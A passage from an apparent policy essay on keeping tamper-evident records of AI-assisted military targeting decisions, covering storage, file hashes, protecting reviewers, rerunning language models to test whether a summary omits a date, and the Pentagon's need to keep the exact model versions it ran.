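Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each record takes up two megabytes, mostly a picture of the screen, 1,000 decisions a day produce two gigabytes, and a year's worth would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Drone video takes up far more space, but the record can point to the original file and include its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the video, the code will no longer match. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, since the people who approved a bad strike have a reason to get rid of the evidence.

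Officers may object that such records will be used against them. Some will be, but a record can also protect a reviewer by showing that the date never appeared on her screen, or that she asked for more time and a superior refused. The recorded times need careful interpretation, because a file can stay open for ten minutes without anyone reading it, and an experienced analyst may need only two minutes to read it.

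A record is much more useful if investigators can run the model again. Language models generate text partly at random, so a single rerun may not reproduce the original summary, but a hundred reruns would show how often the model leaves out the date. Investigators could then add the 2019 note to the documents and see whether the summary changes. These tests would show engineers whether a repair works, though they would not reveal every step inside the network.

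To test how the model would have handled the file on the school, the Pentagon needs the exact version it ran, not just the model's name in a log. The Pentagon no longer uses Claude and has not said publicly whether it kept the versions it ran during the campaign against Iran. If it deleted them, investigators can still read any surviving logs, but they can no longer run that test.
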